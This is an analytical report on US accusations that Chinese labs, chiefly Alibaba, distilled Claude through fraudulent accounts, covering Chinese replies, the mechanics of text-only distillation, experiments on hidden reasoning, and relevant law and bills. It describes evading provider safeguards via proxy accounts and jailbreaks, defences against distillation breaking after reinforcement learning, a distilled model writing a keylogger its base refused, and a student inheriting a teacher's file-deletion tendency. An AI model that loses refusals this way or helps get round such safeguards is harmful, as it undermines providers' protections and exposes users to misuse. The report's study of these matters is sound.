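China's Commerce Ministry first responded to the accusations after US officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. A ministry spokesperson said the accusations lack any actual evidence and ignore how quickly Chinese models have followed American ones, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The spokesperson presumably means that there wasn't enough time to copy the American models.

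This argument has some merit. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 less than six weeks before Kimi K3 came out, which is too little time for a developer to collect its answers and build a large model from scratch. But a developer can add distilled answers near the end of training, and older Claude models had been available for much longer.

The ministry replied to the advisory on September 9. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and accused Washington of a double standard. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry said that American companies' research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models.

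The cases in that comparison differ because Chinese developers release many of their models openly, often under licences that allow this kind of use, while Anthropic forbids it. xAI would have been a better example for the ministry. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs in training. The agencies list xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies exploited. So at least one of the alleged victims has apparently done something similar to an American competitor, though nobody has accused it of using thousands of fraudulent accounts.

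The ministry also complained that the geographic restrictions in American companies' user agreements were too broad, and suggested that the distillation allegations were meant to justify them. The timing does not support this in Anthropic's case, because it barred Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, five months before it first publicly accused a Chinese lab of distilling Claude.

AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes a less specific reply from Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". None of these replies addresses the accounts that Anthropic says it traced to Alibaba, and a charge of double standards can be fair even if Alibaba did what Anthropic alleges.

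### Who benefits from the accusation

In the letter, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise Chinese labs that distil American models and to tighten restrictions on their access to advanced chips. Both measures would benefit Anthropic commercially by holding back its competitors. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder", meaning to stop others from catching up. Tian is not neutral either, since Anthropic accused SenseTime of unauthorised distillation in September.

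Critics also see hypocrisy in Anthropic's complaint. Music Business Worldwide reports that three music publishers are suing Anthropic for more than $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs. They allege that it copied lyrics without a licence to train Claude, and Anthropic argues that this was fair use. Critics can reasonably ask why Anthropic should object to others training on its text, but the answer does not help establish whether Alibaba's operators sent the requests.

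Anthropic's interest in the outcome better explains why it publicised the campaign than how it could have invented one. Inventing one would have been a considerable risk, since US officials could have asked to see the logs and Alibaba could have produced contrary evidence. The interest matters more where Anthropic had to use its judgement, such as in deciding which exchanges to count and when the evidence was good enough to name Alibaba. Exaggeration in those decisions would be hard for outsiders to detect.

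OpenAI has similar incentives to Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* notes that both companies were heading towards stock-market listings when OpenAI made its accusation. Although they are rivals, both benefit if customers and officials see cheap Chinese models as copies, so OpenAI's support is weaker evidence than support from a company with nothing to gain.

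The US government has a stake in the accusations. SecureWorld places the advisory within a broader push by the Trump administration against distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day the agencies published the advisory, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to AP. Liu Wei, a laboratory director at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, argues in Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that Washington is treating commercial competition as a security matter to justify more sanctions. That may be part of the motive, but the agencies would also have reason to warn American companies if they believed the campaigns were real.

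| Source | What it could observe directly | What it concludes | Its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests, accounts and payments on its own service | Alibaba was behind the accounts and trained Qwen on the answers | Competes with Alibaba; wants penalties and chip restrictions |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Not disclosed; some details match company reports | Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025; Beijing was probably aware | Part of a wider US policy against Chinese distillation |
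| OpenAI | 16,000 suspicious requests to its own models in two days | People associated with Moonshot ran the core of the activity | Competes with Moonshot; expected to go public |
| Moonshot AI | Its own training data | Denies that Kimi K3 came from distillation | Its reputation, and avoiding sanctions |
| Alibaba | Its staff's use of Claude, and Qwen's training data | No public answer | Avoiding penalties; has American investors |
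| China's Commerce Ministry | Not disclosed | The accusations are baseless and apply a double standard | Protecting Chinese companies |

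## How much a model can learn from another model's answers

Even if Alibaba's operators collected all the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to them, the benefit to Qwen would depend on how much a model can learn from another model's text. Experiments since 2025 suggest that it can learn more than some sceptics think, at least about mathematics and programming. Those sceptics think it can learn very little, because Anthropic's customers never see the probabilities behind Claude's choice of words. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what Qwen gained from Claude.

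### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A developer that owns the teacher can record the probabilities that the model gives to all possible next tokens, and train the student to match them. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the student gives it $q(v)$, training reduces

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_v p(v)\log q(v),$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. A developer that has only the teacher's text knows which token $y$ the teacher wrote, but not how likely the alternatives were. It can only reduce

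$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log q(y).$$

This is the quantity that supervised fine-tuning adds up over a whole reply.

Suppose the teacher is explaining how to find the second-largest number in a list and has just written "First". For the next token, it gives "remove" (as in "remove the repeats") a probability of 0.7, "sort" 0.2 and "check" 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training adjusts the scores from which the student computes its probabilities, and the gradient determines the direction and size of each adjustment. For both objectives, the gradient for each score is the student's probability minus a target. When the student trains on full probabilities, the target is the teacher's probability for that token. When it trains on text, the target is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for the others.

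| What the developer sees | "remove" | "sort" | "check" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the teacher's probabilities | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| The teacher wrote "remove" (70% of the time) | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| The teacher wrote "sort" (20%) | +0.5 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| The teacher wrote "check" (10%) | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |

Training raises a score when its gradient is negative. If the teacher happens to write "sort", the student therefore becomes less likely to write "remove", which is the wrong direction. But over many samples the errors cancel. For "remove", the average is

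$$0.7(-0.5) + 0.2(0.5) + 0.1(0.5) = -0.2,$$

exactly the gradient from the full probabilities, and the other two columns also average to +0.1. This holds for any numbers, because the average of $L_{\text{text}}$ over the teacher's choices is $L_{\text{full}}$.

A student that has only the teacher's text learns from noisy gradients. In the example, the gradient for "remove" from a single sampled token has a standard deviation of about 0.46, more than twice the size of the −0.2 it is supposed to estimate. Averaging over 100 such choices reduces the error to about 0.046, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to below 0.005. A student will rarely see the same sentence that many times, but similar choices come up often. The noise is also much smaller where the teacher is nearly certain. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.99, as it might for a closing bracket in a program, the standard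 deviation is only about 0.1.

The two gradients match on average only if the text is a fair sample of what the teacher would write. A developer that runs the programs the teacher writes and discards the failures no longer has a fair sample. Discarding them usually helps, because the student then learns only from programs that work.

### The objection that text is not enough

Stanislav Fort, an AI researcher, objected in July 2026 that distillation without the teacher's probabilities is too inefficient to matter. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, similarly argues on its blog that harvested text transfers "style and tone, not underlying capability", and it reserves the word "distillation" for training on the teacher's probabilities. In the dispute over Claude the word has its wider meaning, as Toner (2026) explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. MindStudio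 is right that a count of exchanges does not prove that any student improved, but this is true under either definition.

Fort has a point about efficiency. The paper *For Distillation, Tokens Are Not All You Need* proposes training on the highest 5 per cent of the teacher's scores at each step as well as on its text. Developers that own their teachers often use such information, but nobody can do this with Claude through a customer account. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers, which gave it guidance on every token it wrote. Alibaba did something similar within its Qwen3 family, using a big teacher and small students, and reported better results than from reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing time.

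However, an inefficient method can still work. Language models learn most of what they know from text that people wrote, which doesn't include the probabilities of the words they might have written instead. A developer can also compensate for noisy examples by collecting more of them, and the alleged campaign would have provided tens of millions.

DeepSeek tested text-only distillation in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1, according to mlx.void.app's online tutorial *Knowledge distillation*. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone. It fine-tuned another model of the same size on text written by R1, without using R1's probabilities or any reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the first model scored 47.0 per cent and the second 72.6. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on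 R1's text beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this test.

These results refute Fort's objection as a general claim. They don't show that distilling Claude would work as well, because DeepSeek owned R1 and had its complete reasoning traces, while Anthropic withholds Claude's. DeepSeek could also generate as much text from R1 as it liked without anyone closing its accounts.

Alibaba's engineers evidently think text-only distillation is worth doing. *EasyDistill* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit from Alibaba's cloud division that supports distillation with or without access to the teacher's internals. Such tools are normal in AI research, and this one is not evidence that anybody at Alibaba used Claude as the teacher.

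### Why imitation looked much weaker in 2023

MindStudio's claim about style would have been a fair summary of the best-known study of imitation in 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had hardly improved on tests of abilities that the training examples did not cover well. They had acquired ChatGPT's style, including its confident tone, but little of its knowledge.

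Since then, teacher models have begun to write out long reasoning, and student models have become much stronger before distillation starts. A model already trained on a lot of mathematics may only need examples of how to apply it by trying an approach, checking it and going back if it fails.

This would explain why very small collections sometimes have large effects. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that some prominent early reasoning research used traces from Google's Gemini, before Google hid them. In one such project, s1, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 2025 on 1,000 questions with Gemini's reasoning. Its AIME score rose from about 27 to 50 per cent. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so they must mostly have helped the model use what it had already learned.

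In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, sees the same role for distillation in current models. He thinks it matters most in supervised fine-tuning and the stage just before it, where it gives a model its first habits of reasoning. He is more doubtful about Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek and others used Claude in reinforcement learning. He thinks the samples were very few and may have been used only to start an internal model or run a minor experiment.

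Researchers can still mistake imitation for ability. Baseten, a company that sells computing services for AI, trained a small Qwen model on 20,000 examples of GPT-5.2's text, which took about ten hours on eight high-end chips. During training, a second model classified answers as GPT-5.2's or Qwen's, and Qwen learned to produce answers that it misclassified as GPT-5.2's. Baseten presents this as evidence that the method works. But an answer can resemble GPT-5.2's and still be wrong, a problem the human raters missed in 2023.

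### What the hidden reasoning adds

In an experiment published in November 2026, OpenAI measured how much a student model gains from seeing a teacher model's hidden reasoning. The teacher, a model of roughly GPT-6 Astra's class, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. One version learned from what a customer can normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of tools. Another also learned from the exact reasoning traces.

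OpenAI then gave both students a little reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One of these, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as the programs inside web browsers. The scores below are percentages for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count. They come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

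| Benchmark | Stage | Visible text | Exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Fine-tuning only | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Fine-tuning only | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The exact traces helped on both tests, but reinforcement learning changed how much they helped. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student with visible text from almost nothing to 30.6 per cent and narrowed the gap between the two students from 11.8 points to 7.8. On ExploitBench, it widened the gap from 6.4 points to 9.8. The results do not show how much either student gained from the teacher in total. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare them with a third copy that had the same reinforcement learning but never saw the teacher's work.

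The advantage also disappeared when the students had fewer tokens to think with. With about 16,000 tokens, the student with visible text scored 18.0 per cent on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, and the one with exact traces scored 13.6. OKDIARIO adds that, at that stage, exact traces were ahead only at the largest token budget. This may be because a student that has learned to think at length can easily run out of tokens before it finds an answer. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, point out that long reasoning traces teach students to write long, expensive answers, which is partly why they tried compressing the traces before training.

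OpenAI concluded that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber abilities to student models. This is true of students with plenty of computing power, which are also the most dangerous, but it is too strong as a general conclusion. OpenAI plans to repeat the work with other students and training methods.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they found that easily obtained data from commercial models produced the same gains as full hidden traces once the student had further training. This conflicts with OpenAI's result at the largest budget. Different students and tasks could explain the conflict, so it is too early to favor either result.

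The reasoning that Alibaba's operators allegedly had Claude write out falls between OpenAI's two kinds of data. We expect it to be useful based on either study's results.

A provider can also make visible reasoning less useful as training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to do this by changing how the teacher chooses its words. On two sets of mathematics problems, students learned much less from these traces than from ordinary ones when the teacher was equally accurate in both cases. However, a distiller could respond by also training the student with reinforcement learning, and Javaheri and colleagues warn that researchers usually test such defences without this step.

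### How much text the operators could have collected

Anthropic has not said how long Claude's replies were. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, the 28.8 million exchanges in the letter contained about 29 billion tokens of Claude's writing, and the 151 million in the September report contained about 151 billion.

The operators could not have used all of this, because some replies would have been refusals or failed attempts and others would have repeated similar work. The table therefore includes a version in which they kept only a tenth. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens if each example averaged 5,000.

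| Collection | Examples or exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Largest set in the 2023 imitation study | not comparable | 150 million |
| DeepSeek's R1 examples | 800,000 | 4 billion |
| The letter, a tenth kept | 2.9 million | 2.9 billion |
| The letter, everything | 28.8 million | 29 billion |
| September count, a tenth kept | 15.1 million | 15 billion |
| September count, everything | 151 million | 151 billion |

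The amount of text probably did not limit the operators. Even with heavy losses, they would have had about as much as DeepSeek needed. If the replies averaged only 300 tokens, a tenth of the letter's total would still contain almost six times as much text as the largest set in the 2023 study.

One programming job can take dozens of exchanges, so 151 million exchanges may contain far fewer useful lessons. A lab may also use Claude to prepare data rather than to imitate its answers. Anthropic says Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct programmers' working environments from old conversations and judge the quality of answers. Such requests could be more valuable than ordinary ones, but Claude's replies might never go into a training set as text.

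How much the student gains also depends on the developer's other resources. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names computing power as a factor, along with the number of outputs. A lab with too few chips could have a huge collection of outputs and be unable to make full use of it.

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can produce significant gains in the areas the campaigns targeted, such as agentic work and coding, with fewer exchanges than the labs collected. R1 makes this plausible, but Anthropic gave no scores or number of exchanges and did not describe the student model. The comparison is also vague, because the September campaigns range from just over 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million. Every lab Anthropic accused had enough exchanges if 300,000 were needed, but only Alibaba did if the number was 100 million.

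### Looking for Claude in the finished models

If Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's answers, Qwen may show signs of it. The most familiar sign is that a model gives the wrong name when asked what it is. Lambert says Chinese models tend to call themselves Claude because they are fine-tuned on Claude's text and pick up groups of words that often occur together in it.

Researchers have tried to make such observations more systematic. In January 2025, Lee and colleagues asked several models questions designed to expose a false identity and measured how closely their answers resembled GPT-4o's. Qwen-Max, an older Alibaba model, was among the three with the most suspicious answers about identity. The more recent study of Moonshot's Kimi K3 used a better test because it examined whether a fragment of Claude's reasoning would lead the model to reason like Claude. No one appears to have published a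 similar test of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 or 3.7.

Even a clear resemblance could have several explanations. As with Kimi K3, the text could have come from the web or a reseller's logs. Alibaba could also have trained on the output of another model that had learned from Claude. And two good models will often give the same answer because it is correct. For example, any competent programmer would write much the same short program for finding the second-largest number.

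Anthropic could run a more convincing test, because it has at least some of the replies that the suspicious accounts received. Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models, so anyone can calculate how probable a text is under those models. Anthropic could do this for several thousand unusual replies sent to the accounts, and for similar replies that Claude wrote but that were never sent to anyone. If the first group were consistently more probable, the difference would be hard to explain unless Qwen had been trained on those replies or copies of them. A negative result would be less informative, since the operators may have used only a small part of what they collected.

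A test would also have to account for release dates, which do not fit Anthropic's claim neatly. A Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters was already in use by March 7, 2026, more than six weeks before the start of the campaign described in the letter, so none of the 28.8 million exchanges can have helped train it. Alibaba could have used answers from the earlier activity that the US agencies date to late 2025, or used answers from the campaign to train later versions of Qwen 3.5. These are different accusations, and if Anthropic means one of them, it should say which.

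### Whether safeguards are lost

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a student model, but that dangerous abilities can, even if the exchanges contain little about dangerous subjects.

OpenAI's experiment gives some support to the second. Its teacher did programming and defensive work, yet the students scored higher on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, when they had its exact reasoning. But finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it, so the skill tested was close to the skill taught. Anthropic says its own research also shows the effect in biology, where the skill gained would be further from the ordinary questions, but it has not published the results.

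The first claim rests partly on how safeguards work. Some of Claude's safeguards are separate classifiers that check requests and replies. These run on Anthropic's computers, so a student model cannot inherit them from text. Claude is also trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a student can learn from this only if its examples include refusals. A developer that wants working answers will tend to discard refusals.

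A student can also lose existing safeguards. AI Productivity's *Distilled AI Models Can Lose Safety Training While Keeping Capabilities* describes a test in which Joe Rork compared the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 with crow-9b, a version further trained on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The original Qwen refused to write a keylogger, a program that secretly records what a person types, but crow-9b wrote a working one.

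Rork used only three prompts and one pair of models, so this evidence about distillation is mostly anecdotal. The effect may not have come from Claude's text in particular, because in 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals, whoever wrote the examples.

The test also complicates the simplest version of Anthropic's warning. If Anthropic is right that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, the model that refused may be a distilled model. Alibaba could have added its own safeguards, so they didn't have to come from Claude.

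Distillation can pass on safe behaviour, but a developer that wants this has to take some care. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) found that training reasoning models on safe answers taken directly from DeepSeek-R1 did little to make them safer. The models improved substantially when the researchers corrected particular faults in those answers.

Unwanted behaviour sometimes transfers unintentionally. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an experiment by Dang, Xie and Younis, who gave a teacher model a strong tendency to delete files. They trained a student model only on the teacher's work on safe, unrelated tasks and removed every example with a word related to deletion, but the student still picked up the tendency. This probably matters less for Claude and Qwen, because when Cloud and colleagues studied a similar effect in 2025, traits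 passed through unrelated data only if teacher and student had started from the same model or a very similar one.

When the user is a government, any danger from distillation comes from the extra ability it gives a model rather than from missing safeguards, because a government can ask its own companies for a model that does what it wants. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek's models.

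Safeguards matter more when a developer releases a model's weights to everyone, as Alibaba often does. Even if Alibaba trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, anyone with the weights can train it further and weaken those refusals, deliberately or by accident, while keeping most of its abilities. Once someone has downloaded a Qwen model, Alibaba can't change that copy's safeguards or cut off the user's access, as Anthropic can with Claude when it finds abuse.

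## Whether the law treats this as theft, and what Washington has done

Training a model on Claude's answers isn't theft in the ordinary legal sense, because Anthropic still has the answers and the model that wrote them. If Anthropic's allegations are true, its best claims are probably for fraud and breach of contract, and possibly for unauthorised access to a computer. All three depend on how the operators gained access to Claude. American law protects Anthropic much less against what a company does with the answers afterwards.

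*Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) concludes that distillation is "not obviously illegal", but it considers a competitor that holds valid accounts, pays its bills and respects the rate limits. Anthropic alleges that a customer barred by its rules used false identities, which gives it a better legal case than it would have against such a competitor.

### What Anthropic would have to prove

For breach of contract, Anthropic would have to show that Alibaba agreed to its terms, broke them and caused a loss. Agreement could be the hardest to show, because a contract binds only the parties to it. If a reseller opened the accounts, the reseller broke the terms and Alibaba may not have. This probably matters most for the second pool of accounts, which looks like a reseller's because it also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic could argue that the reseller was Alibaba's agent,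 or that Alibaba knowingly induced it to break its contract. Either argument would need evidence of dealings between Alibaba and the reseller, which Anthropic's own logs are unlikely to contain. If the operators paid for their use, Anthropic would also have to put a price on the help it gave a competitor to show a loss.

Fraud requires a knowingly false statement that leads the victim to hand something over. Lying about one's identity or location to open an account fits this well. The case would be simple if the operators used a stolen card, but if they paid in full, they could argue that Anthropic lost nothing. That defence has been weak in federal criminal cases since *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove an economic loss if the defendant obtained money or property through a material lie. Prosecutors would still have to persuade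 a court that access to Claude counts as property, and identify who lied.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. Tiwari thinks it does not cover a paying customer with a valid key who uses the system as designed but for a forbidden purpose. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* rates the Act's chances higher in cases that involve fraudulent credentials. The Supreme Court left some room for both views in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) because it did not decide whether a contract alone can make access unauthorised.

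Anthropic would do better to rely on its bans. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that breaking a website's terms was not enough to make a company liable, but that Power broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to the second pool. If Anthropic can show that the same people were behind both, it has a similar argument, although it has not said whether it ever told Alibaba directly to stop.

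#### Trade secrets and copyright

Trade-secret law bars people from using improper means to acquire information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret, but nobody alleges that the operators obtained them, and any customer can get answers from Claude. Tiwari's most promising precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Although anyone could look up a single quote, the appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that using a bot to collect so much of it could be improper.

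Compulife's case is an imperfect comparison because the company already had a database, while Claude composed its answers as the operators asked for them. Anthropic would therefore have to identify the secret that the answers together revealed. Federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a trade secret but allows reverse engineering, and a court could find elements of both here.

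Claude's hidden reasoning would be a better candidate for a trade secret, because Anthropic encrypts it. That would help more in a case against Moonshot AI, which allegedly extracted hidden traces, than in one against Alibaba, whose operators allegedly asked Claude to write out new reasoning.

Copyright is the least promising claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Anthropic would have to show that a person contributed enough to Claude's answers to count as their author. The operators, who wrote the requests, would have the best claim to that.

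#### Export control

Export controls restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technical information to foreigners. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Osmonbekov, "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model." The weights stay on the provider's servers, and only text goes abroad. To apply these rules to the alleged campaign, the government would have to show that the text itself was controlled information, which ordinary programming help almost certainly isn't.

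Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the rules by letting the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment. The bill seems better suited to regulating Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad than those that query Claude.

In June the administration went much further and put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted them by the end of the month. Uren thinks the controls would probably have prevented distillation of those two models, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. Alibaba's operators had allegedly been using older Claude models.

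Anthropic does not seem to have sued Alibaba. A lawsuit would let Anthropic demand internal Alibaba records that might show whether Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's answers. Alibaba's lawyers could also examine Anthropic's logs and challenge its claim that Alibaba was behind the queries. The public would therefore probably learn more from a trial than from another letter to the Senate.

### The charge of inconsistency

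Anthropic is complaining about unauthorised training, but music publishers are suing it for training Claude on their lyrics without a licence. After Anthropic made its accusations in February, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", Just Security recounts. The charge has some merit, since Anthropic also built a commercial product from text whose authors had not agreed to that use.

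But the legal questions differ. The publishers own the copyright in lyrics that people wrote, and Anthropic's defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Anthropic probably has no copyright in Claude's answers, so Alibaba would hardly need that defence. Alibaba would have to answer for false identities, which fair use does not excuse. A court could rule for Anthropic in both cases, or against it in both, without contradicting itself.

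The closest parallel is *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025). The judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. If the same distinction applies to Alibaba, the training may have been lawful even if the fraudulent accounts were not. Anthropic can hold that position consistently, but it is awkward because it leaves the company with only a contract to stop developers from training on Claude's answers when they obtain them honestly.

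Just Security also replies that the government has a national-security interest in stopping distillation regardless of what Anthropic did, and that authors can hold AI companies to account in American courts. The second point distinguishes Anthropic from DeepSeek more than from Alibaba, because Alibaba has operations in the United States that a court could reach.

### Sharing threat signals

Hoefer's column first proposed making it easier for companies to warn one another. Antitrust law makes their lawyers nervous about this, because competitors who exchange information can use it to fix prices or jointly shut out a customer. If Anthropic tells OpenAI which payment cards turned up on banned accounts, both can detect fraud better and neither learns anything about the other's prices. But if they agree not to serve a particular reseller, the arrangement starts to look like a boycott, even if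 the reseller deserves it.

Just Security expects that courts would allow narrow sharing of security information, but only after weighing the benefits and harms of each case, so cautious lawyers will slow the sharing down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun sharing information by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Bloomberg reported the same month that uncertainty about antitrust guidance was limiting what they exchanged. Anthropic's request for help from Congress reflects the same worry.

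The government has solved a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not block the sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress added legal protection for such sharing the following year. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation and wants Congress to pass a statute afterward.

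The main proposals do not include that protection. As introduced, H.R. 8283, a House bill on distillation, would give companies a confidential way to report attacks to the Commerce Department, but it does not deal with sharing between companies. In October two members of the House proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

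Sharing would have helped most if Alibaba was distilling OpenAI's models at the same time. The most puzzling part of the case is that the traffic apparently went on for weeks after Anthropic had named Alibaba, and sharing would not have fixed that.

### Penalties, and where the proposals stand

Hoefer's other proposal was to penalise offenders, which the White House had said in April it would consider. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Kratsios' memo accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaking models (getting round their safeguards). Kratsios promised to share information with American companies and help them build defences. On penalties, he promised only to "explore a range of measures", which Uren found almost funny. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, urged the White House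 to say which legal powers it meant to use.

The US government already has several ways to punish a foreign company. The Commerce Department can put the company on its Entity List, after which exporters need a licence to sell it American technology. Officials need only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is acting against US security or foreign-policy interests, which is a lower standard than Anthropic would have to meet to win in court. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can also declare an emergency and freeze a foreign company's American assets. The bills in Congress would therefore add less power to punish than their titles suggest. They would mainly require the government to investigate and publish its findings.

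#### The House bill

U.S. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on April 15, 2026. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The attacker must also get round access controls, use fraudulent credentials or break terms that forbid such training. Anthropic's allegations against Alibaba involve all three. Under the bill, officials could infer the attacker's purpose from the volume, coordination and timing of the requests, which make up much of the evidence that Anthropic described in February.

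The definition of a "fraudulent account network provider" is also broad. It covers any foreign business that knowingly gives people in China accounts to get past a model's location restrictions, whether the customer is Alibaba or a student. But the provider has to be foreign, so a shell company registered in the United States might not count.

The government would have 180 days to identify attackers and would then publish a list of those active in the past year. That one-year limit could exclude all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter. If the president signed the bill on December 20, 2026, for example, the deadline would be June 18, 2027, and a list published that day would cover attacks since June 18, 2026. The exchanges in the letter all took place before then, so only the later traffic in the September report could put Alibaba on the list. Huizenga kept the one-year limit in the revised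 text he offered in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would have added his bill to the annual defence bill.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects that federal sanctions would depend on private terms of service, which vary between companies and often change. Maldonado would limit sanctions to cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This would still cover the allegations against Alibaba, but not a foreign researcher who used an account in their own name to train a small classifier on Claude's answers.

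Maldonado also wants a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list, because officials would probably rely on what AI companies told them. That reliance seems to be the bill's most serious weakness. Officials could not publish a company's confidential information on the list without its permission, so Anthropic could supply confidential evidence against a competitor and then block its release. Just Security expects more from the required reports to Congress, which could show how much each Chinese lab depends on distillation, something nobody outside the labs knows now.

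The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Huizenga's attempt to attach it to the defence bill apparently failed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* does not list H.R. 8283 among the technology provisions of the version the House passed in July, and Tiwari still describes it as in committee in November.

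#### The Senate bill and the final defence bill

In June, Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim were preparing a defence-bill amendment to penalise Chinese companies that distil American models, Music Business Worldwide reported. On August 5 they introduced a separate bill, the BLADE Act. Its cosponsors included Tim Scott, one of the two senators to whom Anthropic had addressed its letter. The bill would have the government identify and expose foreign distillers and authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them, according to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026).

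The official record of the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after its referral to the Senate Banking Committee, which Scott chairs. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that legislators circulated parts of the proposal in November as possible additions to the final defence bill.

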